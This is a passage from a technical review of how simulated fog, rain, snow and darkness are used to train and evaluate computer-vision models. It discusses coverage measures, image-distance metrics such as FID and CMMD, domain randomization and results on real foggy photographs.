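To test whether minimal sample distance predicts error more generally, Mintun and colleagues took nine basic edits, five geometric and four of colour, and made a training scheme from each of the 512 possible subsets. They trained a network with each scheme and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of Common Corruptions, which has 15 corruptions at five severities. For each corruption, they ranked the schemes by minimal sample distance and by error. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they matched exactly, exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.68 for fog.

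The correlation was weak for image compression (0.33), pixelation (0.35) and brightness (0.27). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single property that varies a lot from image to image, so their features may represent it poorly. The measure may therefore be a bad guide for developers simulating darkness.

A transformation can resemble a corruption without being designed to. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, none of the training schemes included motion blur, but networks trained with geometric edits did much better on blurred images than a network trained on clean ones. The schemes overlaid several shifted copies of a photograph, which looks much like blur. Colour edits did not help. This supports the part of premise 2 that requires a transformation to have the right effect on the model but not to simulate the cause accurately.

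The correlation does not prove that closeness alone lowers the error. A scheme with more edits will usually come closer to any corruption, and the added variety might help for other reasons. However, adding an edit that brightens some pixels brought the schemes much closer to impulse noise but hardly any closer to motion blur, so the measure reflects resemblance to specific corruptions.

Augmentation that matches the wrong property of a shift can lower accuracy on that shift. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) made random noise whose typical strength matched that of simulated fog at every spatial frequency (each pattern width and direction). Training with this noise lowered accuracy on the simulated fog at all five severities, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lightest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest. One likely reason is that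 fog reduces the contrast of objects, whereas the noise adds random patterns without reducing the original contrast.

The minimal sample distance can also overstate coverage, because it measures the distance to the average of the test corruption. If the target ranges from light mist to dense fog, a single example of moderate fog gives a low value but leaves both ends uncovered. Mintun and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring each severity separately. Developers would have to do the same, and they would need samples of the target condition to measure against. This is harder with real fog, because the formula compares each altered image with its unaltered original. ACDC's clear photographs of the same places could serve as rough substitutes for the originals.

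### The range of severities

Levy Birkental and colleagues tested their two drone detectors at ten densities of artificial fog. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the share of the gap closed, measured against the clear-trained detector's score in clear weather (0.567).

| Attenuation coefficient β | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear and foggy images | Share of the gap closed |
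|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 63% |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.463 | 73% |
| 0.09 | 0.088 | 0.408 | 67% |
| 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.314 | 51% |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | 0.093 | 13% |

The detector trained on clear images lost a third of its score in the lightest fog, so a test with only clear and very foggy images would not show where most of the loss occurs. Training on fog helped at every density, but only a little at the highest.

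That last result probably arose because the thickest fog hid the drones. Poor coverage does not explain it, because the training images contained all ten densities in equal numbers. Levy Birkental and colleagues assumed, as in IA-YOLO, that depth is greatest at the centre of the image, where most of the drones are. If the greatest depth is also the same as in IA-YOLO, about 25 units, then β = 0.14 leaves e^(−3.5), or 3%, of a drone's contrast. This is a failure of premise 3, and adding denser fog to the training data would not help.

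β is also a poor guide to severity unless the developer knows how deep the fog is at the object. When the researchers spread the fog evenly over the image at the same β of 0.05, the clear-trained detector scored 0.492 instead of 0.373. They also checked whether drones near the centre tend to be further away. Distance from the centre explained less than 1% of the variation in the drones' apparent size, so the rule does not track real depth. A developer who copies a range of β from another study may therefore simulate quite different weather.

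Training and testing both used all ten densities, so the experiment does not show whether a model works at densities between those it trained on. A developer could check this by training on every second density and testing on the others. Interpolation seems likely to work if the steps are small, because images at an in-between density would closely resemble those at the densities on either side. The size of a step depends on its effect on the image, not on the change in β. For example, visibilities of about 670, 290, 160 and 90 m leave 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of an object's light at 50 m. Equal steps in β would leave larger gaps among the light fogs, where the drone detector lost most of its score.

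Extrapolating beyond the training data is riskier. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Accuracy fell only slightly at first, from 99% on upright digits to 95% at 15 degrees, but then dropped to 75% at 30 degrees, 44% at 45 and 17% at 90.

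Widening the range of angles in the training data raised the angle at which the network began to fail. Cody and colleagues trained one network on digits rotated by 15 degrees and another on digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees, then tested both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The first classified about 73% correctly overall and the second about 85%. The comparison is biased toward the second network. It trained on 12,000 images rather than 9,000, a third of the test was at an angle it had trained on, and some of its training images seem to have been in the test, because the researchers had only 10,000 images at each angle and tested on all of them.

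How fast a model's error rises with severity may also depend on how much of the image the condition affects. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) reports a test of ten noise strengths on image regions of different sizes. Stronger noise made little difference in small regions but raised the error sharply when it covered much of the image. The network used test-time adaptation, so the result may not apply to augmentation. If it does, severity matters more for fog, which covers the whole view, than for a raindrop on the lens.

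### Combinations of conditions

Conditions often occur together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If a developer varies fog, rain, darkness, glare and road wetness at four levels each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Rendering a large set of street scenes in every one of them would take a lot of computing time.

Software testers have a standard remedy, the covering array, which is a small set of configurations that contains every combination of levels for any two factors. The smallest useful case has three factors with two levels each. Four configurations are enough, although there are eight in total:

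| Air | Light | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Day | Dry |
| Clear | Night | Wet |
| Fog | Day | Wet |
| Fog | Night | Dry |

A small set of training configurations can include every pair of conditions, such as fog with darkness and darkness with a wet road. Five factors with four levels each form ten pairs of factors, and each pair of factors has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 160 pairs of levels. Each configuration contains ten of them, so 16 well-chosen configurations can contain all 160.

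The small table has no foggy night on a wet road. A model might handle any two of these conditions but fail when headlights light up the fog and also reflect off the road. In the larger case, the 16 configurations include only 160 of the 640 possible triples, and covering every triple would take at least 64 configurations. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, this approach assumes that a few interacting factors cause most failures. Engineers found that pattern in conventional software, where it seems to hold well, but it is less clear for vision models in bad weather, where each condition removes some of the remaining contrast.

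Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to compare two datasets. Let *A* be the set of all combinations of *t* factor levels that occur in the training data, and *B* the set of all those that occur in the target conditions. Their measure is the share of target combinations that the training data lacks:

$$\text{missing share} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

If the target includes all 1,024 weather combinations and the training data contains the 16 configurations, the fraction of the target's pairs of conditions missing from the training data is 0, and the fraction of triples missing is 0.75. If heavy snow never occurs with strong sun in the target, that pair does not count as missing.

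Cody and colleagues tested this measure with their rotated digits. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and where it lies in the feature space of a second network. They then split the images into those in which every pair of factor levels had occurred in training and those with at least one new pair. Among digits rotated 45 degrees, accuracy was 49% on the covered images and 18% on the others, so the measure can distinguish easier from harder images even at the same rotation.

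It was much worse at predicting how harmful a condition would be. Between 15 and 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from training stayed between 5% and 10%. At 90 degrees, the network classified only 21% of the covered images correctly. The likely reason is that the angle of rotation was not one of the factors. Similarly, a developer who leaves glare off the list can reach full coverage with no glare in the training data. (Cody and colleagues emphasise the reverse measure, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images, which did rise steadily with the angle. But it measures what the test lacks, which is not what a developer choosing training data needs to know.)

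The SoS-VO, an online community for research on the science of security, recommends in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that developers use coverage to find samples that fill the gaps. But when Cody and colleagues trained the upright-digit network further using only rotated images that contained new pairs, its accuracy on rotated digits did not improve. Mixing such images into a random sample made learning slower. Adding images from the whole region of the feature space where new pairs occurred worked better. For weather, this would mean adding a range of foggy, wet nights with ordinary traffic, not only the few scenes that supply missing pairs of conditions.

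A single example of each combination is also unlikely to be enough. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many software faults appear whenever certain inputs occur together, so one test can reveal each of them, whereas a model learns from repetition. In their pilot study with classical learning algorithms, performance could rise or fall when some combinations became more common than others, and more data did not always remove the effect.

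A covering array is often unnecessary when the filter runs quickly. If the program sets a new level for each of the five factors every time it loads a photograph, 100 passes through 3,000 photographs produce 300,000 images, an average of nearly 300 for each of the 1,024 combinations. Arrays are more useful when each configuration takes a lot of time or work to produce, as with rendered scenes, slow generative models or real photographs collected for a test.

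### Classes that rarely appear in a condition

Training a model to recognise cars in fog might also help it recognise other objects in fog. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of transfer in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, using images of Japanese characters in 49 classes. They rotated each training image once by a random angle and removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. In other versions of the experiment, they varied the background brightness or stroke thickness.

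They then measured how much the same kind of transformation changed a network's predicted class probabilities $\hat P$ on new images:

$$\text{eKLD} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big]$$

Here *x*′ is a transformed copy of *x*, and *D*_KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A value of 0 means the transformation does not change the predictions. For all three transformations, the value rose as the classes got smaller. The networks had learned invariance to rotation for common characters but not for rare ones.

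Showing the rare classes more often late in training reduced the problem but did not remove it, because repeating the same five rotated characters adds no new rotations. In another test, every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes only had more transformed copies. The pattern remained, which suggests it was largely caused by a lack of varied transformations rather than a lack of original images.

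This is encouraging for developers who know the transformation, because they can apply it to every class. A fog filter, for example, changes the whole photograph, so every object in it appears in fog. When Zhou and colleagues kept varying the stroke thickness of all classes throughout training, accuracy averaged over classes rose from 39.5% to 53.6%. Varying background brightness in the same way raised it by only 2 points.

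The risk returns when only some photographs are suitable for simulation. If a class appeared in 60 photographs and one in six were usable, as in Foggy Cityscapes, about ten would remain. Automatic checks on generated images can have the same effect, especially if they reject small or unusual objects more often than cars.

When the developer has no formula for simulating a condition, a generative model can transfer variation from common classes to rare ones. Zhou and colleagues adapted MUNIT to learn how images vary within a dataset, without class labels, and used it to alter images from the small classes. On a German traffic sign dataset with as few as five images of some signs, this raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 75.2%. When they also altered images from the large classes, accuracy was only 66.2%, which they attribute to the lower quality of the generated images. The method did not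 improve results on iNaturalist, a much larger dataset of 8,142 species.

Transfer of this kind can work only if the condition affects all classes in much the same way. Fog roughly does, but at night cars have headlights and pedestrians don't, so a model that has learned how cars look at night has learned little about how people look. Each class that looks different at night in its own way needs its own night-time examples. Zhou and colleagues add that a dataset with balanced classes can still be unbalanced in other ways. For example, a driving dataset might have plenty of foggy motorways but no foggy car parks.

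### When more simulated variety stops helping

Mintun and colleagues also varied how many different transformations a network trains on. They used AugMix, which applies random chains of edits to copies of an image and blends the results. AugMix normally makes a new transformation for every image, which adds up to about 5 million during training. Training with a fixed random set of about 1,000 gave the same average error on CIFAR-10-C.

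About 100 transformations were enough to outperform the full scheme when they were the ones closest to the test corruptions. CIFAR-10-C has 75 combinations of corruption and severity, so 100 transformations provide only one or two close matches for each. Training only on close matches raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point over the full scheme, in which they are rare, while training only on the most distant transformations lowered it by about 5 points. Adding a missing condition therefore seems better than repeating one that the training data already includes.

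These numbers count transformations, each applied to many different photographs during training, so a developer with 1,000 foggy images has much less to train on. The tests also used simulated corruptions, so they don't show where the gains level off on real fog. If performance keeps improving on simulated fog after it has stopped improving on real fog, adding more densities of the same simulated fog is unlikely to help, and improving the simulation or collecting real images makes more sense. New places matter separately, because in Gao and colleagues' theory the error keeps falling as the number of cameras grows.

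### A procedure for choosing coverage

The evidence supports some parts of the following procedure better than others.

1. List the conditions in which the system will operate, using weather records and reports of past failures, and describe their severity in physical units where possible. This step rests mostly on judgement, but the rotated digits show what happens when an important factor is missing from the list.
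2. Extend each range to the worst severity at which the sensor still records the objects. The experiments with rotation support covering the range instead of relying on extrapolation, and those with drones show that training brings little once the evidence is nearly gone. Spacing the levels by their effect on the image is a reasonable guess that a developer can check by leaving some levels out of training.
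3. Start with about half of the training images transformed, then try a smaller share. The drone experiment shows that half can work and that it has a cost in clear weather. The mixture experiment suggests that less may be enough, but only for a nearly perfect simulation.
4. If the simulation is cheap, draw all the factors at random for each image. If it is expensive, use a covering array for pairs and add the triples that seem most dangerous, such as fog at night on a wet road. The counts are mathematically certain, but the assumption that pairs cause most failures comes from software testing.
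5. Count how often each class appears in each condition, and create more varied examples where the count is low. The controlled experiments of Zhou and colleagues support this directly, though on images much simpler than street scenes.
6. Add more variety until performance on a separate set of real images stops improving, and check each severity and class as well as the average. Gains did level off on CIFAR-10-C, but a developer has to measure where they do so for real weather. Without real images, simulated severities left out of training can reveal gaps in the range, but not whether the simulation resembles the real condition.

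## Whether simulated images have to look real

Adding more simulated fog stops helping if the fog differs from real fog in a way that affects the model. Premise 2 doesn't specify how closely the two must match, and researchers disagree about it. Some hold that simulated images help to the extent that they resemble real images of the target conditions. Others hold that wide variation can replace realism, because a model trained on enough random colours and lights will handle real images as one more variation.

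### Measuring the distance between sets of images

Testing whether resemblance helps requires a way to measure it. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* (2017) introduced for evaluating image generators. A program runs both sets of images through Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs, and records the 2,048 numbers in its second-to-last layer for each image. It then computes the mean μ of these features for each set and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary, separately and together:

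$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if the feature averages 10 in real fog and 7 in simulated fog, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, the FID is 9.

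In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) object that a mean and a covariance fully describe image features only if the features follow a normal distribution, which they don't. A set containing only light and dense fog can have the same feature mean and covariance as a set that covers every density, so the FID between them could be zero. FID also needs many images, because it requires estimating about 4 million covariance entries. In their test, the FID of one generator became reliable only above 20,000 images.

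They also compared FID with human judgement. They stopped an image generator early to make its pictures worse, and raters preferred the pictures from the full version in 92.5% of 1,633 comparisons. The early-stopped version still had the better FID (18.4 against 21.4, where lower is better).

Their alternative, CMMD, takes its features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions, and compares images in pairs:

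$$\text{CMMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here *x* and *x*′ come from one set, *y* and *y*′ from the other, and *k* is near 1 for similar images and near 0 for very different ones. If the sets have the same distribution, pairs across the sets are as similar as pairs within them, and the terms cancel. (Published values are multiplied by 1,000.) CMMD's results matched the raters' judgements and were consistent on small samples. However, it can only detect differences that CLIP represents. *M3-Score* (2026) points out that CLIP was trained on natural images and lacks specialised medical knowledge, so CMMD may be unreliable for simulated tissue stains.

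### Resemblance and training gains in A-BDD

Assion and colleagues measured both distances for their 35 sets of altered driving photographs. For comparison, they altered the same 1,820 photographs in 15 ways with Albumentations, an open-source library of image filters. The table shows some distances to the real rain photographs in BDD100K, the dataset from which the originals came:

| Images compared with real rain | FID | CMMD |
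|---|---|---|
| Real rain | 60.5 | 0.02 |
| Simulated wet street with lens droplets (level 4) | 62.0 | 2.15 |
| Real overcast photographs | 64.9 | 0.38 |
| Real clear photographs | 73.6 | 0.64 |
| The closest Albumentations set by FID | 80.9 | 1.46 |

The wet-street images are closer to real rain by FID than clear photographs or any other simulated set, but by CMMD they are more than three times as far from it as clear photographs are. FID is hard to interpret here, partly because real rain compared with itself (first row) scores 60.5 when it should score about zero. This is probably because there were only 500 photographs, so much of every FID value in the table may come from the small samples.

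Both measures also respond to differences other than weather. On average, the 35 sets were further from the rain photographs in ACDC than from those in BDD100K (an FID of 129.3 against 74.3), because ACDC was shot on different streets with a different camera. Of all 50 sets, the closest to ACDC's rain photographs was made with an Albumentations filter that adds sun glare, at 116.0. ACDC's own clear photographs were closer still, at 83.8. *TRIG* (2026) also cites evidence that resizing and compressing images changes their FID.

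Assion and colleagues argue that FID's disagreement with human raters matters little for their purpose, since simulated rain has to affect a network the way real rain does, whether or not it looks real to people. This is reasonable, but a driving model may use different features from Inception and CLIP, which, as they acknowledge, were not trained for driving.

Their second test used the weather classifier, which assigns each image to fog, rain, snow or sun. They trained only its last layer, on 4,310 photographs from the internet, and it classified 78.5% of real ACDC photographs correctly. For 12 of the 35 sets, it put over 70% of the images in one class. Assion and colleagues treat this as evidence that the simulations contain the features of real weather, but the class was often wrong. The classifier chose fog for nine of the 12 sets, five of which were meant to show rain, and sun for the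 other three. It recognised rain in at most 52% of a set's images, the same as for the best Albumentations set. A-BDD was clearly better only for fog, which the classifier recognised in over 99% of the images in its best set, against at most 44% for Albumentations.

A set can be close to real rain and even closer to real fog, so Assion and colleagues also defined a contrastive score for each kind of weather *i*:

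$$\text{C-CMMD}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\text{CMMD}_j}{\text{CMMD}_i} - (n-1)$$

CMMD_*i* is the distance to real images of weather *i*, and *n* is the number of kinds of weather, here four. The score is 0 if a set is equally far from all four, and 3 if it is half as far from rain as from each of the others. Across the 35 sets, this score correlated strongly with the number of images the classifier assigned to the class (0.96 for fog, 0.90 for rain and 0.80 for sun). The equivalent score based on FID had almost no correlation for rain (0.02).

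To test whether the images are useful for training, Assion and colleagues took a segmentation network trained on BDD100K, trained a separate copy further on each set, and tested the copies on real rain from ACDC. Across the 35 A-BDD sets, those closer to the real rain tended to give a higher mIoU. The correlation between distance and mIoU was −0.77 for FID and −0.53 for CMMD, and the researchers conclude that FID in particular can help to choose training data.

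The FID correlation depends on a few extreme sets. Eight sets have an FID above 132, and they produced most of the worst results. They are all five dense fog sets and the three strongest versions of the rain mixture, which the classifier classified as fog. Without them, the published values for the other 27 sets give a correlation of about +0.3, so sets further from real rain did slightly better, if distance mattered at all. Each set also had only one training run, so chance could explain differences of a few tenths of a point.

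The individual results are consistent with this. The most useful set, which adds light rain streaks and an overcast sky, was further from ACDC's rain than the ordinary BDD100K training photographs were (126.0 against 124.1). Of 800 images from this set, the weather classifier labelled only 54 as rain, and 399 as snow. The most useful Albumentations set, a fog filter, had the largest distance of all 50 sets (234.7) but outperformed 28 of the 35 A-BDD sets. The rain-streak set was closer than the ordinary photographs when measured by CMMD, but the published CMMD table has identical values in all nine columns for one A-BDD rain mixture and one Albumentations filter, which suggests a copying error in at least one row.

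FID therefore seems able to identify simulations so extreme that they do harm. It did not help to choose among the rest.

### Realism judged by vision-language models

Judging realism directly might work better than using feature statistics. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, March 2026) compared two filter libraries with four generative image editors. Each method added fog, rain, snow and night to the same 40 clear photographs from ACDC. Three models that accept images and text (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each saw the original beside the altered version and accepted the altered version only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged.

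The researchers also measured each altered image's distance from real images of the intended condition in CLIP's feature space, then subtracted its distance from real images of all four conditions together. This subtraction reduces the influence of features that all street scenes share.

| Method | Type | Accepted | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | Generative | 94.8% | 53.7 |
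| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 90.2% | 57.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 | Generative | 85.8% | 46.5 |
| Flux Kontext | Generative | 62.6% | 99.9 |
| imgaug | Filters | 26.3% | 201.5 |
| Albumentations | Filters | 24.2% | 299.6 |

The filters came closest to the generative editors in fog, where the judges accepted over 60% of the filtered images. They did badly on snow and night, which require changes across the whole scene, such as different lighting or snow that has settled on surfaces. Both libraries use simple operations, such as adding noise for rain or changing brightness for fog, so their scores are weak evidence of how realistic fog would look if made with the optical formula and accurate distances.

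The judges accepted only 93.3% of real rain photographs and 91.7% of real snow photographs, so these rates are a fairer comparison for the editors than 100%. The judges accepted Qwen's rain images as often as real rain, and two editors' snow images slightly more often than real snow. The higher snow scores don't show that the edited images are more realistic than photographs. As Ruck and colleagues point out, an editor may add heavier snow than a typical snowy photograph shows, which makes the condition easier to recognise. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the altered ones, so it may have noticed artefacts that the other two missed. A network trained on the altered images could also learn to use such artefacts.

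The reasons for rejection matter more for training than the scores do. For 97.5% of the imgaug images that the judges rejected, their only complaint was that the weather looked false. For 74.0% of the rejected GPT-Image-1 images, their only complaint was that the scene had changed. The filters usually fail by producing unrealistic weather, which leaves the labels valid, whereas the best editors fail mainly by changing the scene, which violates premise 3. A developer who chose the most realistic images could therefore end up with more wrong labels.

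Ruck and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the images and didn't train a model on them, so the study doesn't show whether more realistic images improve performance. They were looking for realistic test images. Testing a model on unrealistic snow may reveal little about how it would perform in real snow, but training on such images might still help.

### Random variation in place of realism

Domain randomization does not try to make any single image realistic. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, used it to teach a network to locate an object on a table from one camera image. They rendered every training image with a fast, crude renderer and changed the following at random:

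- the colours and patterns of the objects, table, floor, background and robot, with each surface in a plain colour, a gradient or a checker pattern
- the number, position and shininess of the lights
- the position, angle and field of view of the camera
- the positions of the objects, including up to ten others that the network had to ignore
- the amount and type of image noise.

The simulated target objects had accurate shapes and sizes. In 480 webcam photographs of eight simple shapes, taken from 70 to 105 cm away, the network located the objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Using the network's location estimates, a robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. It also picked up a can of Spam from among other groceries in nine of ten attempts, although the other groceries did not appear in the network's training images.

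The network needed varied surfaces more than varied positions. With 10,000 training images, performance fell markedly when the images used fewer than 1,000 different combinations of textures and lighting. Once there were 1,000 combinations, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000. Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time. The table shows the average error on real images, in centimetres:

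| Training | Object alone | With other objects | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No added noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Camera fixed | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains the method with a simple formula. An image *o*(*x*, *e*) depends on relevant properties *x*, such as the position of an object, and irrelevant ones *e*, such as its texture. Training minimises the average error over both:

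$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_e\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x,e}\big[\ell(o(x,e),\,y)\big]$$

If the label *y* does not depend on *e*, training can teach the network to ignore *e*. Targeted augmentation works on the same principle. According to *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020), data augmentation can only change an image after the camera or renderer has produced it, while domain randomization can also change the simulator's settings. Domain randomization can therefore move a lamp and let the renderer redraw the shadows.

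### Brain scans of any contrast

Billot, Greve and colleagues (2023), in *SynthSeg*, applied domain randomization to brain scans. The brightness of a tissue in an MRI scan depends on the scanner and its settings. White matter is brighter than grey matter in one common type of scan and darker in another, so a network trained on one type can fail on the other. SynthSeg trains on no real scans at all. It starts from maps that assign each point of a brain to a structure, and makes a new training image at every step:

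1. The program picks a map and rotates, stretches and warps it at random.
2. It draws a random average brightness and spread for each structure and fills in every point accordingly. Grey matter may be nearly white in one image and nearly black in the next.
3. It adds a smooth brightness distortion, as real scanners do, and changes the overall contrast.
4. It picks a slice direction, spacing and thickness, blurs the image to match, and reduces its resolution.
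5. It enlarges the result to the original grid and trains the network to recover the warped map at full detail.

The program makes each image from its labels, so the labels fit exactly. Billot and colleagues trained the network for 300,000 steps and tested it on 5,000 real scans of six types, including CT, at ten resolutions. It was almost as accurate as networks trained on real, labelled scans when those networks were tested on the type of scan they were trained on, and it needed no retraining for other types. The preprint, *SynthSeg* (2021), reports that it also outperformed domain adaptation on every dataset, slightly when the new scans resembled the old ones and considerably when they differed a lot.

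Many of the training images look like no real scan. In a later review, *Synthetic data in generalizable, learning-based neuroimaging*, Gopinath, Hoopes and colleagues (2024) explain that their group goes well beyond the realistic range so that the network learns not to rely on any particular contrast. But Billot and colleagues still used real data to choose the range, since they tuned its limits on a validation set.

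### Ranges that miss reality or extend too far

Random variation works only if it includes the variation that will occur in use. In the experiments of Tobin and colleagues, leaving other objects out of the training images raised the error from 1.8 to 7.2 cm when such objects appeared in the test, even though the lights, textures and camera varied as widely as before. Similarly, random contrast doesn't produce a tumour or an infant's brain, and Gopinath and colleagues warn that a network trained on maps of healthy adult brains may struggle with infants or severe disease.

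Developers therefore often adjust a simulator to match the physical system as closely as they can before they randomise it. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes this as the usual first step and gives OpenAI's 2018 work on a robot hand as an example. The match remains rough, but the random variation is then centred near the real values, so a moderate range is enough to include them.

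Too much random variation can remove information that the model needs. Random colours suit a model that must find a cube of any colour, but they would make it impossible to learn what a red traffic light means. On some brain scans, a lesion stands out mainly by its brightness, so random contrast could hide it. Even when the extra variation removes nothing important, the model has more to learn from the same number of images.

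One way to set the range of variation is to widen it during training. OpenAI's 2019 robot hand, which learned to turn a Rubik's cube, used a method called Automatic Domain Randomization. Training begins with little variation, and the program widens the range of a setting, such as the size of the cube, when the robot performs well at the current limit. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes this as creating incrementally more challenging simulated environments. The gradual increase avoids giving the robot impossible tasks at the start. However, success in simulation doesn't show that the range includes real conditions, and widening the range can't add a property that the simulator lacks. The same paper describes another method that uses real data to set the range. Researchers run the real robot, compare its behaviour with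 the simulation, and adjust the random settings until the two match.

### Which features have to be accurate

The two positions conflict less when realism is judged feature by feature. The robot experiments used unrealistic colours and lighting but kept the shape of each object correct, and the label depended on shape. SynthSeg generates image contrast at random but takes its anatomy from maps of real brains. Both methods keep the features that the task needs realistic and randomize those that the model should ignore.

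FID and CMMD do not make this distinction. A wrong sky colour and a missing pedestrian both contribute to the distance, in proportion to how strongly each affects the Inception or CLIP features. This could explain why distance predicted so little among the 27 less extreme A-BDD sets.

FID also penalises variety. Suppose again that one feature averages 10 in real fog, with a standard deviation of 1. A narrow simulation centred on 7 has an FID of 9, as before. A randomised simulation that spreads evenly from −10 to 30 also averages 10, but its standard deviation is 11.5, so its FID is about 111. However, 5% of its images fall between 9 and 11, where most real images are, compared with 2.3% for the narrow simulation. A developer who chose by FID would reject the set that covers real fog better. The minimal sample distance described earlier avoids this fault because it measures only the distance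 to the nearest match.

A developer combining the two approaches for fog would accurately simulate how contrast falls with distance, because that determines which objects the model can still detect. The colour of the fog, the brightness of the sky and the camera's colour balance could vary beyond what is realistic. Simulated night images have less room to vary, because the positions of headlights and lit windows help to identify objects in the dark. In both cases the developer has to know which features the task uses, and a wrong guess is hard to notice without real images.

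### A safety argument for synthetic data

A manufacturer may have to justify its use of simulated weather to a safety assessor. Assion and colleagues propose that such a case rest on three kinds of evidence:

- **Visual appearance:** the images look like the real condition to people.
- **Algorithmic similarity:** networks respond to the images as they do to the real condition, as measured by FID, CMMD or a weather classifier.
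- **Performance boost:** training on the images improves performance in the real condition.

The performance gain should decide whether simulated images are good training data, because it is the only one of these measures that tests whether learning transfers to real conditions (premise 5). The robot experiments succeeded with images that would not pass as real. In A-BDD, the set that helped most in real rain would have failed the weather classifier's test. Editing can also remove an object that the label describes and still leave the image looking convincing.

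Appearance and similarity are still useful for screening. Looking at a sample of images takes minutes and can reveal a missing car, and a very large FID can indicate that a filter has changed the images too much. Unlike the performance test, neither check requires labelled photographs of the real condition. Assion and colleagues had ACDC's labelled rain photographs for that test. A team without such photographs would have only appearance and similarity, which are weaker evidence, and should present any expected gain in real rain as a prediction.

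## Results on real fog, rain, snow, darkness and seasons

Labelled photographs of real bad weather are scarce, so most tests of whether learning from simulated weather carries over to real weather (premise 5) are small. A bigger problem is that hardly any include a control network trained further on unaltered images.

### Fog

Sakaridis and colleagues tested Foggy Cityscapes on a set of 101 real photographs called Foggy Driving. They took 51 around Zurich with a phone and found the other 50 on the web, so both the cameras and the weather differ from those of Cityscapes. Dilation10, the segmentation network in their main experiment, scored 34.9 mIoU on Foggy Driving after training only on clear photographs. Further training on 498 photographs with simulated fog (β = 0.01, a visibility of about 300 m) raised this to 37.8.

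Nearly all of the gain came from common classes. The average over the ten classes that appear often in Foggy Driving, such as road, car and person, rose from 52.4 to 57.4. Given the average over all 19 classes, the other nine, which include bus, rider and bicycle, must have risen only from about 15.5 to 16. But the 101 photographs contain too few of these objects to show whether the fog training really helped so little with them.

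Object detection gave a similarly uneven result. The researchers trained a Fast R-CNN detector on Cityscapes, then on 550 images with light simulated fog, and tested it on the 33 real photographs with fine labels. The added training on simulated fog raised average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3, but average precision for people stayed at 10.3.

The segmentation gain also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Dilation10 reached 37.8 with a rate that shrank during training, but only 34.4 with a constant rate, which is lower than before the fog training. The choice of schedule made a bigger difference (3.4 points) than the fog training did (2.9). Because the researchers compared the two schedules on Foggy Driving, the test set, part of the reported gain may come from picking the schedule that scored better there.

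Tests on simulated and real fog differed on how dense the training fog should be. On simulated fog, a network trained at one density did about equally well at all lighter densities and got worse only at heavier ones, which suggests that training on dense fog is safe. On real fog, the network trained at β = 0.02 scored 36.1, compared with 37.8 at β = 0.01 and 37.6 at β = 0.005. Sakaridis and colleagues infer that Foggy Driving contains mostly light and medium fog. Even if it does, the simulated results imply that the network trained on denser fog should have done about as well. Either the simulation misses something about light fog, or the difference is due to chance, which is quite possible with so few images.

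Another way to deal with fog is to remove it from each photograph before the network processes it. Sakaridis and colleagues tried three fog-removal methods on photographs given to the Dilation10 network trained on clear images. The network scored 34.7, 29.9 and 29.3, all below its 34.9 on the untouched photographs. They suggest that adding fog to a clear image is easier than removing it from a foggy one, so it produces fewer artefacts.

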